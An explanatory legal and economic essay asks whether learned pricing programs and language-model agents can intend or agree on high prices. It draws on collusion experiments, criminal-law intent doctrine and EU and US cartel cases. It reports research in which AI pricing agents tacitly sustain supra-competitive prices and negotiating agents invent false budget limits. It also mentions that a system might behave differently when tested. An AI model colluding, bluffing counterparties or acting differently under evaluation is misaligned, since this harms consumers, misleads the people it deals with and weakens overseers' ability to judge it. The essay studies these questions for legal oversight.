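# Intention and agreement in learned AI agents: what the law asks and what tests can show

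## The question and the agents it is asked about

Competition law, contract law and criminal law rely on concepts such as agreement and intent, which judges and legislators developed for people. Software now does some of what these concepts regulate, and the best-studied case is setting prices. Suppose two online shops sell the same books. Each owner hands pricing over to a program whose only task is to earn more, and neither knows that the other has done the same. Profits dip for a while, then both prices rise and settle well above their earlier competitive level. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) starts from a similar case, in which neither manager understands the program or could have predicted the prices it would set. Nobody met or exchanged messages. The question is whether the programs intended the high prices and whether they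 agreed on them.

### What an overseer would do with the answer

An overseer is anyone who must judge, predict or correct what an AI agent does, whether a regulator, a court, a developer, or the shop that runs the program. Overseers care about intention and agreement most obviously because they need to decide whether somebody broke a rule. On Harrington's reading of the American cases, firms may lawfully charge high prices and react to each other's prices in ways that keep them high. The law forbids them to reach that state by agreement, and courts look for communication as evidence of an agreement. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the traditional picture of two merchants plotting in a tavern and points out that an authority that searches for explicit deals will not find one between learning algorithms. Harrington concludes that the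 two shops would probably escape liability, because their managers shared no understanding and he doubts that a court would find one in the programs.

Intent can also determine how serious a breach is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a higher standard for manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally than for those whose agents cause it negligently or by accident.

Ascribing an intention to a program can also help predict its behaviour. Suppose one of the shops stops publishing its past prices. If each program keeps its price high because of how the other would react to a cut, prices should fall once one program can no longer see the other's cuts. If each program prices high regardless of how the other would react, prices should not change. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran roughly this comparison with language models as sellers.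 Prices were 22% above the competitive level when both sellers could see their rival's past prices, and 7% above it when only one could. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to it. By that measure, ascribing an intention to a pricing program is worthwhile if it predicts something that the price record alone does not.

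Stephen Breyer, as an appeals judge in 1988, explained that courts leave mutual price reactions alone because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors. A remedy may be easier to devise when a program sets the price, since an authority can inspect or test the program and a developer can alter it. The right change depends on what keeps the price high. If the cause is a learned rule, the program needs retraining. If it is a line in the program's instructions, that line needs rewriting, and if it is a shared data feed, the data needs to be limited.

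Keppo and colleagues doubt that an authority needs to look inside the agents. They argue that consumers lose money to high prices whatever process produces them, and that language models are so opaque that measuring outcomes is the only feasible diagnosis for now. They are right about the harm, but today's prices don't reliably predict later ones, and their own results show how far prices move when the sellers' circumstances change.

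### Three senses of "intends"

Felt intention here means the feeling of resolve that a shopkeeper may have when intending to raise a price. Whether a program could feel anything of the kind is a question about consciousness.

A functional intention is a state that functions as an intention by picking out an outcome and steering action towards it. Definitions of this sort are common in philosophy and computer science. *Can AI systems have free will? (2026)* treats a belief as a system's picture of how the world is, and a desire as its picture of how the world should become, or as a ranking of the possible outcomes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) applies the idea to a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. This description doesn't require settling whether a thermostat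 has a mind. Chalmers also explains that the kind of state matters, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Similarly, in the case of the shops, a program might represent that its rival will match a price cut without having the rival's high price as a goal.

Other writers make a similar distinction. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a work of legal scholarship, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense when discussing AI agents. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* defends ascribing beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense of those terms, but urges more caution about ascribing conscious experience.

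A critic will object that the program is a mechanism that only behaves as if it had aims. Harrington illustrates this objection with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to give correct answers in Chinese. The man understands nothing, and Searle concludes that a computer following a program understands nothing either. If Searle is right, this counts against a "meeting of minds" between two pricing programs, at least for a court that takes the phrase literally. A functional criterion is unaffected, because it concerns the role a state plays in producing behaviour, whatever the state is made of or feels like.

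Such a criterion is harder to apply than to state. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring agents from the outside on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, each from 0 to 4, and taking the plain average. They say the method has not yet been validated, and their worked example, a contract-drafting assistant that scores about 3, is hypothetical. Averaging can also give the same score to an agent with a fixed purpose but no foresight and an agent with foresight but no fixed purpose, which an overseer would want to treat differently.

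Attributed intention is a status that the law confers. Courts impute the intent of senior officers to a company, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency*, without looking for a mind in the company itself. The law can also attribute actions without attributing intent. In 2024, the United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Its commentary describes such systems as tools with "no independent will". To apply the rule, a court asks who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited, and need not examine the system's internal workings.

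Functional and attributed intention can be used together. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use how goal-directed an AI system was as a proxy for intent, to trace fault back to the people who built or used it. The tests below concern functional and attributed intention and leave open whether AI agents have felt intention.

### The two shops in numbers

In the example used below, shops A and B simultaneously choose a high or a low price each round. The first number in each cell is shop A's profit, and the second is shop B's.

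| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A prices low** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the shops meet only once, each does better with the low price whatever the other does: 14 beats 10, and 6 beats 2. So both price low and earn 6, although both would prefer 10. (This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

When shops set prices repeatedly, each must consider how its rival will respond tomorrow to the price it sets today. A reward-punishment scheme is a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for undercutting. In the harshest version, a shop keeps its price high until either shop undercuts, then prices low forever. Harrington defines collusion by the presence of such a scheme rather than by high prices, which could have other causes, such as a government price floor. Collusion is tacit when the shops sustain the scheme only by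 reacting to each other, without communicating.

Whether the scheme holds depends on how much the future counts. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and in the round after that 0.81. If shop B follows the harsh scheme, shop A can compare its two courses:

- Staying high is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.
- Undercutting brings 14 now and 6 in every later round, which is 14 + (0.9 × 6) / (1 − 0.9) = 14 + 54 = 68.

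Keeping the price high earns much more. For a general discount factor *d*, shop A keeps its price high if 10 / (1 − *d*) is at least 14 + 6*d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 10 ≥ 14 − 8*d*, so the scheme holds for any discount factor of at least 0.5. The threat is also credible, because once either shop is pricing low for good, the other's best reply is to price low too.

A temporary punishment can keep both shops' prices high if it lasts long enough. If both shops went back to high prices after one low round, undercutting would be worth 14 + 5.4 + 81 = 100.4, slightly more than keeping prices high. With two low rounds, undercutting is worth about 97, so neither shop gains by it.

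Now suppose that both programs price high in every round, whatever happens. The price record is the same, 10 each per round. But neither program punishes a price cut, so a shop that noticed this could undercut for ever and collect 14 / (1 − 0.9) = 140. To tell the two situations apart, an overseer has to find out what each program would do if the other cut its price.

### Reinforcement learners

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. For a shop, the reward is each round's profit. The program's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Here, the policy sets this round's price based on the last round's two prices.

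Q-learning is a simple way to arrive at a policy. The two shops' last prices can form four combinations, and the program has two prices to choose from, so it keeps a table of eight numbers. Each number is a value estimate, a running guess at the total discounted profit that follows from choosing that price given that combination. The program usually chooses the price with the higher number, but occasionally tries the other in case the table is wrong.

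After every round, the program corrects one entry. Suppose the entry for "price high when both priced high last time" is 60, the value of low prices forever, and that the best entry for that situation is also 60. Both the program and its rival price high, and the program earns 10. The shops are then back in the same situation, which is worth 54 after discounting. Adding the profit of 10 gives a new estimate of 64. The program moves the entry only part of the way to 64, because one round may be misleading. At the learning rate of 0.15 that Keppo and colleagues used for their Q-learners, the entry rises from 60 to 60.6.

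Computer scientists call this kind of learning "model-free". The program has only the table, and no model of the market or of its rival from which it could work out the consequences of a price before trying it. The table can still contain a reward-punishment scheme. If the higher number is for the high price when both shops priced high last time, and for the low price in the other three situations, the program will punish an undercutter by pricing low for ever, without having worked out the 100 or the 68.

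The question is whether there is an intention in those eight numbers. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality (2025)* finds it plausible that an agent directly rewarded for an outcome desires that outcome. It treats belief as less certain, since an agent without a model may not know whether its action can bring the outcome about. Such an agent is an awkward case for a functional account, because its behaviour looks purposeful but the mechanism behind it is very simple.

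### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, a text record of past events and written reasoning. The model is a large network that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a given passage. Its internal settings usually stay fixed while it works, but its context, the text it receives at each step, changes. A pricing agent's context might include the owner's instructions, the latest sales and notes from earlier rounds, which serve as its memory. Tools let the agent act on what it writes, for example by looking up a rival's price, changing a listing, sending a message or starting another agent. Mukherjee and Chang treat tool use as a key difference from earlier generative systems, which could produce a plan but not carry it out.

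Such agents already set some real prices. Keppo and colleagues cite Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop, and Delta Airlines' announcement that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares.

A language model often writes out reasons before it acts, whereas a Q-learner leaves no such record. One of Keppo and colleagues' sellers kept its price at $1.65 in round 52 and wrote that it was avoiding price wars with its opponent. Keppo and colleagues treat such passages as only suggestive evidence of intent, because the written reasons may not be what determined the price.

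For oversight, the most important difference between the two kinds of agent is how their behavior can change. A trained policy usually needs retraining, while a language-model agent can change how it reacts after reading one new sentence. Keppo and colleagues trained their Q-learners until the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row, then froze some of them. A frozen Q-learner still reacts to its rival's last price, because its table includes those reactions, but it cannot learn new ones. When Keppo and colleagues paired two patient sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, prices settled 57% above the competitive level. When the sellers were also told to avoid collusion, but not how, prices settled 29% below it. Each condition had only five runs, but the gap is large.

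Instructions can affect the prices that agents set without mentioning collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents (2026)* describes an earlier experiment with two sets of instructions, neither of which asked the agents to coordinate. One stressed long-run profit, while the other added that lower prices can increase the quantity sold. Prices were substantially higher under the first set, although those agents already understood that lower prices can increase sales. The added words seem to have changed how the agents approached the task rather than what they knew about it.

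A claim about what a language-model agent intends therefore has to specify the text the agent was working from. An auditor can examine a frozen Q-learner from a copy of its table, but for a language-model agent the auditor needs the model and the instructions and notes it had at the time. A shop that keeps only the price history has lost those instructions and notes, which are part of the agent.

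## What the law means by intent

Some acts are lawful or unlawful depending on why a person does them. Traders cancel orders all the time, but in the United States the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits "spoofing", which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before another trader can fill it. A spoofer and an honest trader who changes her mind may leave identical records. If a bank's program has taught itself to trade, somebody has to decide what would count as the program intending to cancel an order. Criminal law has the most detailed rules on what counts as intent in people.

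### Four kinds of intent

Direct intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, however unlikely. In a problem from Oxford University Press's *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for law students, Peter sets out to kill Olive with a plan he expects to fail, and she dies of an allergic reaction after brushing her teeth. Peter intended to kill her, because that was his purpose.

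A person who carries out a plan also directly intends any intermediate result the plan needs, which lawyers call means-end intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however good his motive. Means-end intent is the most relevant kind for pricing programs. If shop A's program keeps its price high so that shop B will do the same, B's high price is a means to A's profit.

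Oblique intent means acting while practically certain that an outcome will follow, without aiming at it. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He would be content for the passengers to survive, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided how certain a defendant must be that his act will cause serious injury before a jury can find that he intended it. A father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Murder requires an intent to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that the father had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords replaced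 the murder conviction with manslaughter because the jury should have been asked whether he had foreseen serious injury as a virtual certainty. Lord Steyn said the judge's wording had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He accepted that, under the stricter test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction.

Ulterior intent is an intent to do something later. A person who possesses drugs with intent to supply them commits a crime before supplying anyone. Such intents often depend on a condition. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had no intent to kill, because he would have killed only drivers who refused to hand over their keys. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence. A reward-punishment scheme has the same conditional form, since a program that follows one will set a low price if its rival undercuts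 it, which may never happen.

Many US states have adapted the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from the American Law Institute. The code separates purpose from knowledge. A person acts purposely when causing a result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates knowledge with a campaigner against child labour who blows up a factory. She would prefer not to hurt the night guard, but is practically certain that the blast will kill him. If she had wanted the guard dead, she would have acted purposely. If she had known only of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a guard was inside, and ignored it, she would have been reckless. If she had been unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it, she would have been negligent.

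Under the Code, "with intent" means with purpose. The campaigner therefore intends the guard's death under the *Woollin* test but not under the Code. Anyone who asks whether a program "intended" a result needs to say which rule they mean.

### Wanting, believing and acting on the belief

In 1990, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff proposed that a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring X about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* applies this account to programs.

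The requirement to act because of the belief is easy to overlook. Suppose the owner of shop A wants shop B to close and believes that a price cut might achieve this. She cuts her prices, but only because she needs to clear old stock before moving. Although she has the wish and the belief, and makes the same price cut as someone trying to drive shop B out of business, she does not cut her prices with the intention of closing shop B.

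Duff also offered a test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. The insurance bomber's plan would succeed even if every passenger survived, so he does not directly intend their deaths. The man with the bribe fails if the mayor turns him down, so he does directly intend the mayor to accept.

### How courts prove intent

Courts have to determine these mental states without access to anyone's mind. In *R v Moloney* (1985), a House of Lords case, a soldier and his stepfather had been drinking and competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won and, by his account, his stepfather then dared him to pull the trigger. He did, killing his stepfather from about six feet away. The trial judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind" and had to infer the soldier's intent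 from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

The judge had also told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees as probable. The Lords disagreed, and again replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Foresight can be very strong evidence of intention, but it is not itself intention. Lord Bridge held that the only issue was whether the soldier had realised, as he pulled the trigger, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather.

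A court could avoid this difficulty by presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts. English law did so for several years. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver had killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, and the House of Lords treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Jurors may still infer that a defendant intended a natural and probable result, but they need not, and they must consider all the evidence.

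The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they choose to do. Jurors might have thought that they had to find intent, or that the defendant had to disprove it. The Court held that the instruction was unconstitutional on either reading, because the state must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

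Knowledge is somewhat easier to prove. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. A manager who strongly suspects what a pricing program is doing gets little protection under a rule like this by deliberately not checking.

Besides imputing an officer's intent to a company, courts can combine what several employees know. If one bank clerk knows about a set of payments and another knows that the bank must report such payments to the regulator, a court may hold that the bank knew both facts, although neither clerk did. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) call this an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account.

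### Ashton's definitions for programs

Ashton turned the criminal-law rules into definitions for programs that learn their own behaviour. By his definition, a program directly intends a result if:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe the result, or infer it;
- by its own estimate, the action can cause the result;
- it aims at the result.

"Aims" is hardly clearer than "intends", so Ashton offers a substitute for the last condition. The program aims at a result if it would have chosen another action had this one been unable to produce that result. Under this test, a high rate of cancelled orders is not enough to show intent to spoof, because the program may have placed every order to have it filled, then cancelled when the market moved. An auditor would need to find out whether the program would have placed the orders if it could not cancel them.

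The other kinds of intent build on this one. For example, a video site might train a program to keep users watching, and the program might learn to show some of them upsetting videos. If users stay longer only when they are upset, the program intends to upset them as a means of keeping them watching. If upsetting them is unnecessary but almost certain to happen when they watch longer, the program obliquely intends to upset them. If the program is already set to show upsetting videos to users once they click on a particular kind of video, it has an ulterior intent towards users who have not clicked yet.

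Ashton's version of oblique intent requires only that the result be nearly certain if the plan succeeds. This closes a gap in the Code. If the insurance bomber's device has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are far from practically certain when he plants it, but they are if the bomb works. Ashton also excludes results that the agent is trying to prevent, so a robot surgeon that attempts a desperate operation does not intend the patient's death, even if death is very likely.

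All of this requires the program to have some model of what its actions cause and some ranking of outcomes. Like a person, the program must judge causes using its own model, so an error in that model is no defence. The program can also intend an outcome that it fails to bring about.

The Q-learner that sets shop A's prices meets several of the conditions easily. It chooses between two prices, so it could have acted differently. Its reward ranks outcomes by profit, which is a reasonable stand-in for wanting. After training, once its table is frozen, it also has a commitment in Ashton's sense, because the table fixes what it will do in every situation, including after a price cut by shop B. (The philosopher Michael Bratman expects more of a commitment, including that it guides further planning.)

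Foresight is much harder to attribute to the program, because its table contains no prediction of what shop B will charge tomorrow. *Model-Free RL Agents* suggests that training can stand in for belief, because past reward led the program to favour an action. But it concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far. The stretch is even greater for means, because the program has no way to work out that A's profit depends on B's high price, though an auditor who understands the market can.

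Under Ashton's definitions, a program can intend a result only if it can observe or infer that result. Shop A's program receives only the two shops' prices and its own profit, which do not show that some customers can no longer afford books. Oddly, the program therefore cannot intend that harm, even obliquely, however certain the harm is to an economist.

To compensate for the missing foresight, *Model-Free RL Agents* proposes a test for disappointment, similar to Duff's test of failure. Suppose shop A's table contains the harsh scheme, in which one price cut leads to permanently low prices. While both shops price high, A's estimate of its future earnings is 100. If B undercuts, A earns 2 in that round and 6 in every later round, so the estimate becomes 2 + (0.9 × 60) = 56. This is a fall of 44, so B's high price evidently matters to the program's success.

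But suppose a program always prices high and never punishes undercutting. If B undercuts it permanently, the program earns 2 in every round, which is worth 20. An accurate estimate would fall by 80, which is more than the fall for the program that does punish. An umbrella seller is disappointed when the weather stays dry, but she does not open her shop to make it rain. Similarly, a fall in the estimate is evidence of a program's preferences, but it does not show that the program prices high in order to keep B's price up.

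Ashton's substitute for "aims" comes closer. Suppose that A's price could no longer influence B's. A low price would then earn more whatever B did, and a program trained in this new market would learn to price low, which suggests that the high price depended on its effect on B. The frozen program would keep pricing high, because its table would not have changed. The verdict therefore depends on whether "the program" means the table alone or the table together with the training that produced it. *Model-Free RL Agents* favours including the training environment, in which case an auditor needs the simulator or the market data as well as the table. Even then, retraining may show more about the learning method than about a particular table, since a Q-learner that had settled on high prices by accident would also learn to price low in the new market. Formal causal definitions of intention are meant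 to make this comparison between the two markets precise.

Foresight is less of a problem for a language-model agent, which can write out how a rival will probably respond to a price cut. But its commitments are less secure, because a new sentence in its context can change what it will do.

### Has legal intent always been functional?

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to determine what goes on inside an agent. They say courts use intent as a tool for deciding when a contract binds, how much blame someone deserves, and when a risk calls for stricter duties. Courts infer, impute or invent intent as these purposes require. On this view, the question for an AI system is whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve the purposes of a particular area of law, and liability would fall on the people who built or deployed the system.

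Contract law generally judges intent by words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. If a person's undisclosed intention to joke doesn't prevent a contract, the lack of any private mental state shouldn't prevent one either. American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to form contracts that no human reviews at the time.

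Criminal law fits badly with the view that intent requires no hidden mental state. Gervais and Nay stress that judges and juries ordinarily infer intent from circumstances, and they cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952). But judges and juries are still inferring a mental state, and other evidence can show that it was absent. Similarly, a doctor may infer an infection from a fever, but will withdraw the diagnosis if a blood test rules the infection out. In *Moloney*, the conduct looked damning, but the murder conviction still fell because the soldier might not have realised where the gun was pointing. If conduct alone were enough, his awareness would not have mattered. *Morissette* is also an awkward case to rely on, because in *Sandstrom* the US Supreme Court compared the presumption it was striking down to the one in *Morissette*.

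Imputation to companies gives Gervais and Nay better support, since nobody supposes that a company has a mind. But courts start with what employees actually intended or knew and attribute it to the company. In the case of the two shops, there may be nothing to attribute, because neither owner intended or foresaw the high prices.

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "functional". Gervais and Nay mean that intent has a function in the legal system. A functional criterion concerns what a state does in producing an agent's behaviour, and a program can fail to meet it. The criminal cases require some state in the defendant. A functional state might satisfy much of what they require, such as that a person foresaw a result and acted to bring it about, but the Code's phrase "conscious object" may require more.

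Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is the harder case. They would not attribute guilt to an AI system, but would look to the recklessness of people who release one despite a known risk. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin prefer to hold AI to objective standards of behaviour. For other areas of law, Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors: how much initiative the system shows, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether it invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where its owner deploys it. Initiative and persistence are evidence of what a system is aiming at. Opacity is not, though it is a good reason to make a firm explain its product.

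Their own experiments bear mostly on persistence. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server despite missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings introduced by the experimenters. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other approaches, sometimes switching programming language, and when it gave up, it named the obstacle rather than substituting an easier task. This is good evidence that the agent kept pursuing an aim, but the aim came from its instructions. A competition authority would want to know whether a pricing agent had adopted an aim that nobody gave it, such as keeping a rival's price up.

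A second experiment comes closer to that. Gervais and Nay ran 100 negotiations over a software licence between two agents, and found agents inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to bluff. Calling this intentional deception on Duff's account would still require showing that an agent stated the false limit because it expected the other side to believe it.

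### Scoring intent

The scoring method of Chiappetta and Mahari, which they call the Functional Intentionality Test, would measure such tendencies directly. Evaluators would set a system planning problems, tasks that require several tools, and stress tests that disrupt its work. They would then score five dimensions from 0 to 4:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipation of later consequences;
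- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, or a consistent fit between means, ends and explanations.

The plain average places the system at one of five levels. An average below 1 is level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Systems at higher levels would get closer supervision or tighter limits on their tools. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the test or shown that different raters would agree. The thresholds are provisional, and a system might behave differently when it is being tested.

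Suppose an evaluator gave these scores to shop A's frozen Q-learner and to an assistant that answers customers' legal questions. The numbers are invented, but plausible.

| | Pricing Q-learner | Advice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 4 | 2 |
| Foresight | 0 | 4 |
| Volition | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal commitment | 4 | 1 |
| Coherence | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.4** |

Both systems are at level 2, but they differ in the respects that matter most to a court. If the assistant gave advice that ruined a customer, it might have been practically certain of the result, which corresponds to knowledge under the Code. The Q-learner foresees nothing, so by Ashton's definitions it has neither direct nor oblique intent, whatever its score for purpose. The law requires every element to be present, so a high score on one cannot make up for the absence of another.

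The separate scores are more useful than the average. Chiappetta and Mahari use them to recommend safeguards. For a system with high commitment and volition but little foresight, they suggest restricting long-running tasks or the tools it can use on its own initiative. An overseer given only the average of 2.4 would not know whether that advice applied.

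## What the law means by agreement and concerted practice

Unlike an intention, an agreement needs at least two parties. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Harrington explains that courts have in effect replaced all three nouns with "agreement". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Neither text defines an agreement, so judges have worked out the meaning in cases about people, often while answering a narrower question.

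### Four formulas and what they decided

On 23 June 1931, in the middle of the Depression, the tobacco company Reynolds raised the list price of Camel cigarettes from $6.40 to $6.85 a thousand. Its rivals American and Liggett raised their leading brands to the same price that day, although tobacco leaf was cheaper than at any time since 1905. Investigators found no written or express agreement. The government relied on years of matching behaviour, such as the three companies' refusal to buy at a tobacco auction unless the others attended, and the identical price ceilings they gave their buyers.

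In *American Tobacco Co. v. U.S.* (1946), where a jury had found a conspiracy, the US Supreme Court wrote that a jury may do so if the circumstances show "a unity of purpose", "a common design and understanding" or "a meeting of minds". The evidence could be a course of dealing as well as an exchange of words.

The case does not show that matching prices are enough to prove a conspiracy, although the Court's wording seems to cover two programs that raise their prices together. The Court had agreed to decide only whether firms can be guilty of monopolising a market without actually excluding anyone from it, and it took the conspiracy as proved. The companies had also consulted each other about which towns should have a tobacco market.

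*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) concerned the evidence a jury needs to infer an agreement. Monsanto, which made weedkillers, had dropped a discount wholesaler after other distributors complained about its prices. The appeals court thought this sequence was enough. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because distributors naturally complain about discounters and a manufacturer may have its own reasons to act. The Court asked for evidence that tends to exclude independent action and to prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme designed to achieve an unlawful objective".

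The wholesaler still won its case against Monsanto. Monsanto had warned other discount distributors that they would not get enough of a new weedkiller unless they kept to its suggested prices. When one refused, Monsanto complained to that distributor's parent company, and the distributor then told Monsanto that it would comply. This exchange mattered because, as a footnote in the judgment explains, a distributor does not agree merely by charging the suggested price. The manufacturer must also have sought the distributor's assent, and the distributor must have communicated it. If shop B's program keeps its price high only because shop A's program punishes price cuts, it resembles a distributor that complies without giving any assurance.

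The European formulas are similar. In *ACF Chemiefarma v Commission* (1970), quinine makers had extended an export cartel to the common market through what they called a gentlemen's agreement, which they argued did not bind them. The European Court of Justice held that it was still an agreement, because it faithfully expressed their "joint intention" about how to behave in the market.

In *Bayer v Commission* (2000), the EU's Court of First Instance held that an agreement requires a "concurrence of wills". French and Spanish wholesalers had been buying a Bayer heart drug cheaply at home and exporting it to Britain, so Bayer cut their supplies. The European Commission treated this as an agreement not to export, which it said the wholesalers had accepted by continuing to buy. But the wholesalers had looked for ways round the limits, and the court found that they had never accepted the policy.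 The European Court of Justice upheld the ruling on appeal.

### Concerted practice

EU law also covers concerted practices, a form of coordination that falls short of an agreement. Jablonskis (2022) describes the concept as exclusive to EU competition law. The standard definition comes from *ICI v Commission* (1972), in which the European Court of Justice considered three rounds of nearly identical price rises by dye manufacturers between 1964 and 1967. The Court defined a concerted practice as coordination between firms that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition".

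In *Cassella Farbwerke v Commission* (1972), a judgment on another dye maker, the European Court of Justice explained that matching prices were not a concerted practice in themselves but could be strong evidence of one, especially if the matching let firms try to hold prices away from the competitive level. On that passage alone, matching prices set by two self-taught pricing programs might be strong evidence of a concerted practice. But the dye makers had also been in contact. At a meeting in Basel in August 1967, one told others that it would raise its prices by 8% that October.

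In a 1993 judgment on wood-pulp producers, the Court narrowed the use of matching prices as evidence, holding that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. It also held that the producers' practice of announcing prices to customers each quarter was not in itself an infringement. If two programs each learned from public prices, that learning is another explanation for their matching prices.

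EU law requires contact between competitors for a concerted practice. In *Suiker Unie and Others v Commission* (1975), the European Court of Justice dealt with sugar producers accused of protecting each other's home markets, partly by channelling exports to particular buyers. The producers objected that nobody had shown a plan, but the Court replied that a concerted practice does not need one. Each firm must decide its own policy independently, though it may adapt "intelligently" to what its competitors do or will probably do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own intentions, if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition.

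A single contact between firms can be enough for a concerted practice. *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) concerned a June 2001 meeting where representatives of Dutch mobile networks discussed cutting dealer payments, starting around September. The European Court of Justice divided a concerted practice into three parts: the firms concert with one another, they then act in the market, and the concerting causes the conduct. An authority has to prove the concerting. If a firm then stays in the market, the court must presume that it took account of what it learned, unless the firm proves otherwise.

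The Court also held that the parties' intention is not essential in deciding whether a practice restricts competition, although a court may consider it. A program's owner therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that the program never aimed to harm competition, although the coordination itself must still be knowing.

The *Eturas* case (2016) shows what a firm has to know when the contact takes place through software. Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system, E-TURAS. On 27 August 2009, its administrator sent a message through the system's internal mailbox saying that discounts above 3% would automatically be cut to 3% from 2 p.m. that day. The administrator then changed the software so that agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

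None of the agencies replied expressly, and some said they had never read the message. The Lithuanian competition authority still found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, because each could assume that the others would apply the cap.

The European Court of Justice rejected part of this reasoning in its judgment, which EU Law Radar reprints in *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. Under the presumption of innocence, a court cannot conclude that recipients ought to have known a message's content merely because it was sent. If there is other consistent evidence, the court may presume that they knew, as long as they can rebut the presumption, for example by proving that they never looked at the message. An agency that knew and stayed silent may have tacitly assented. It could show that it had not taken part by pointing to an objection it sent to the administrator, a report it made to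 the authorities, or evidence that it regularly gave discounts above the cap.

Silence can therefore count as acceptance in Europe, whereas the *Monsanto* footnote requires one side to have sought assent and the other to have communicated it. But even in Europe, someone has to be aware of the plan.

### Why tacit collusion is lawful

According to Harrington, the phrases courts use to define agreement all describe a mutual understanding that firms will restrict competition. Two shop owners have such an understanding if each follows a reward-punishment scheme and knows that the other does too. But they break no law if they reached it only by watching each other's prices. Judge Richard Posner explained in 2010 that the Sherman Act doesn't require sellers to compete with each other, but forbids them to agree or conspire to stop competing. Courts therefore ask how the firms reached their understanding.

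One reason is Breyer's difficulty in finding a remedy, and another is the difficulty of proof. Suppose shop A raises its price and shop B does the same the next day. Perhaps both now pay more for books. Or perhaps A's rise was an invitation, and B accepted it because A would otherwise have gone back to its old price. The prices would be the same in either case. If the law punished only the invitation and acceptance, shop owners could not be sure when they were breaking it, and Harrington argues that this uncertainty would weaken deterrence.

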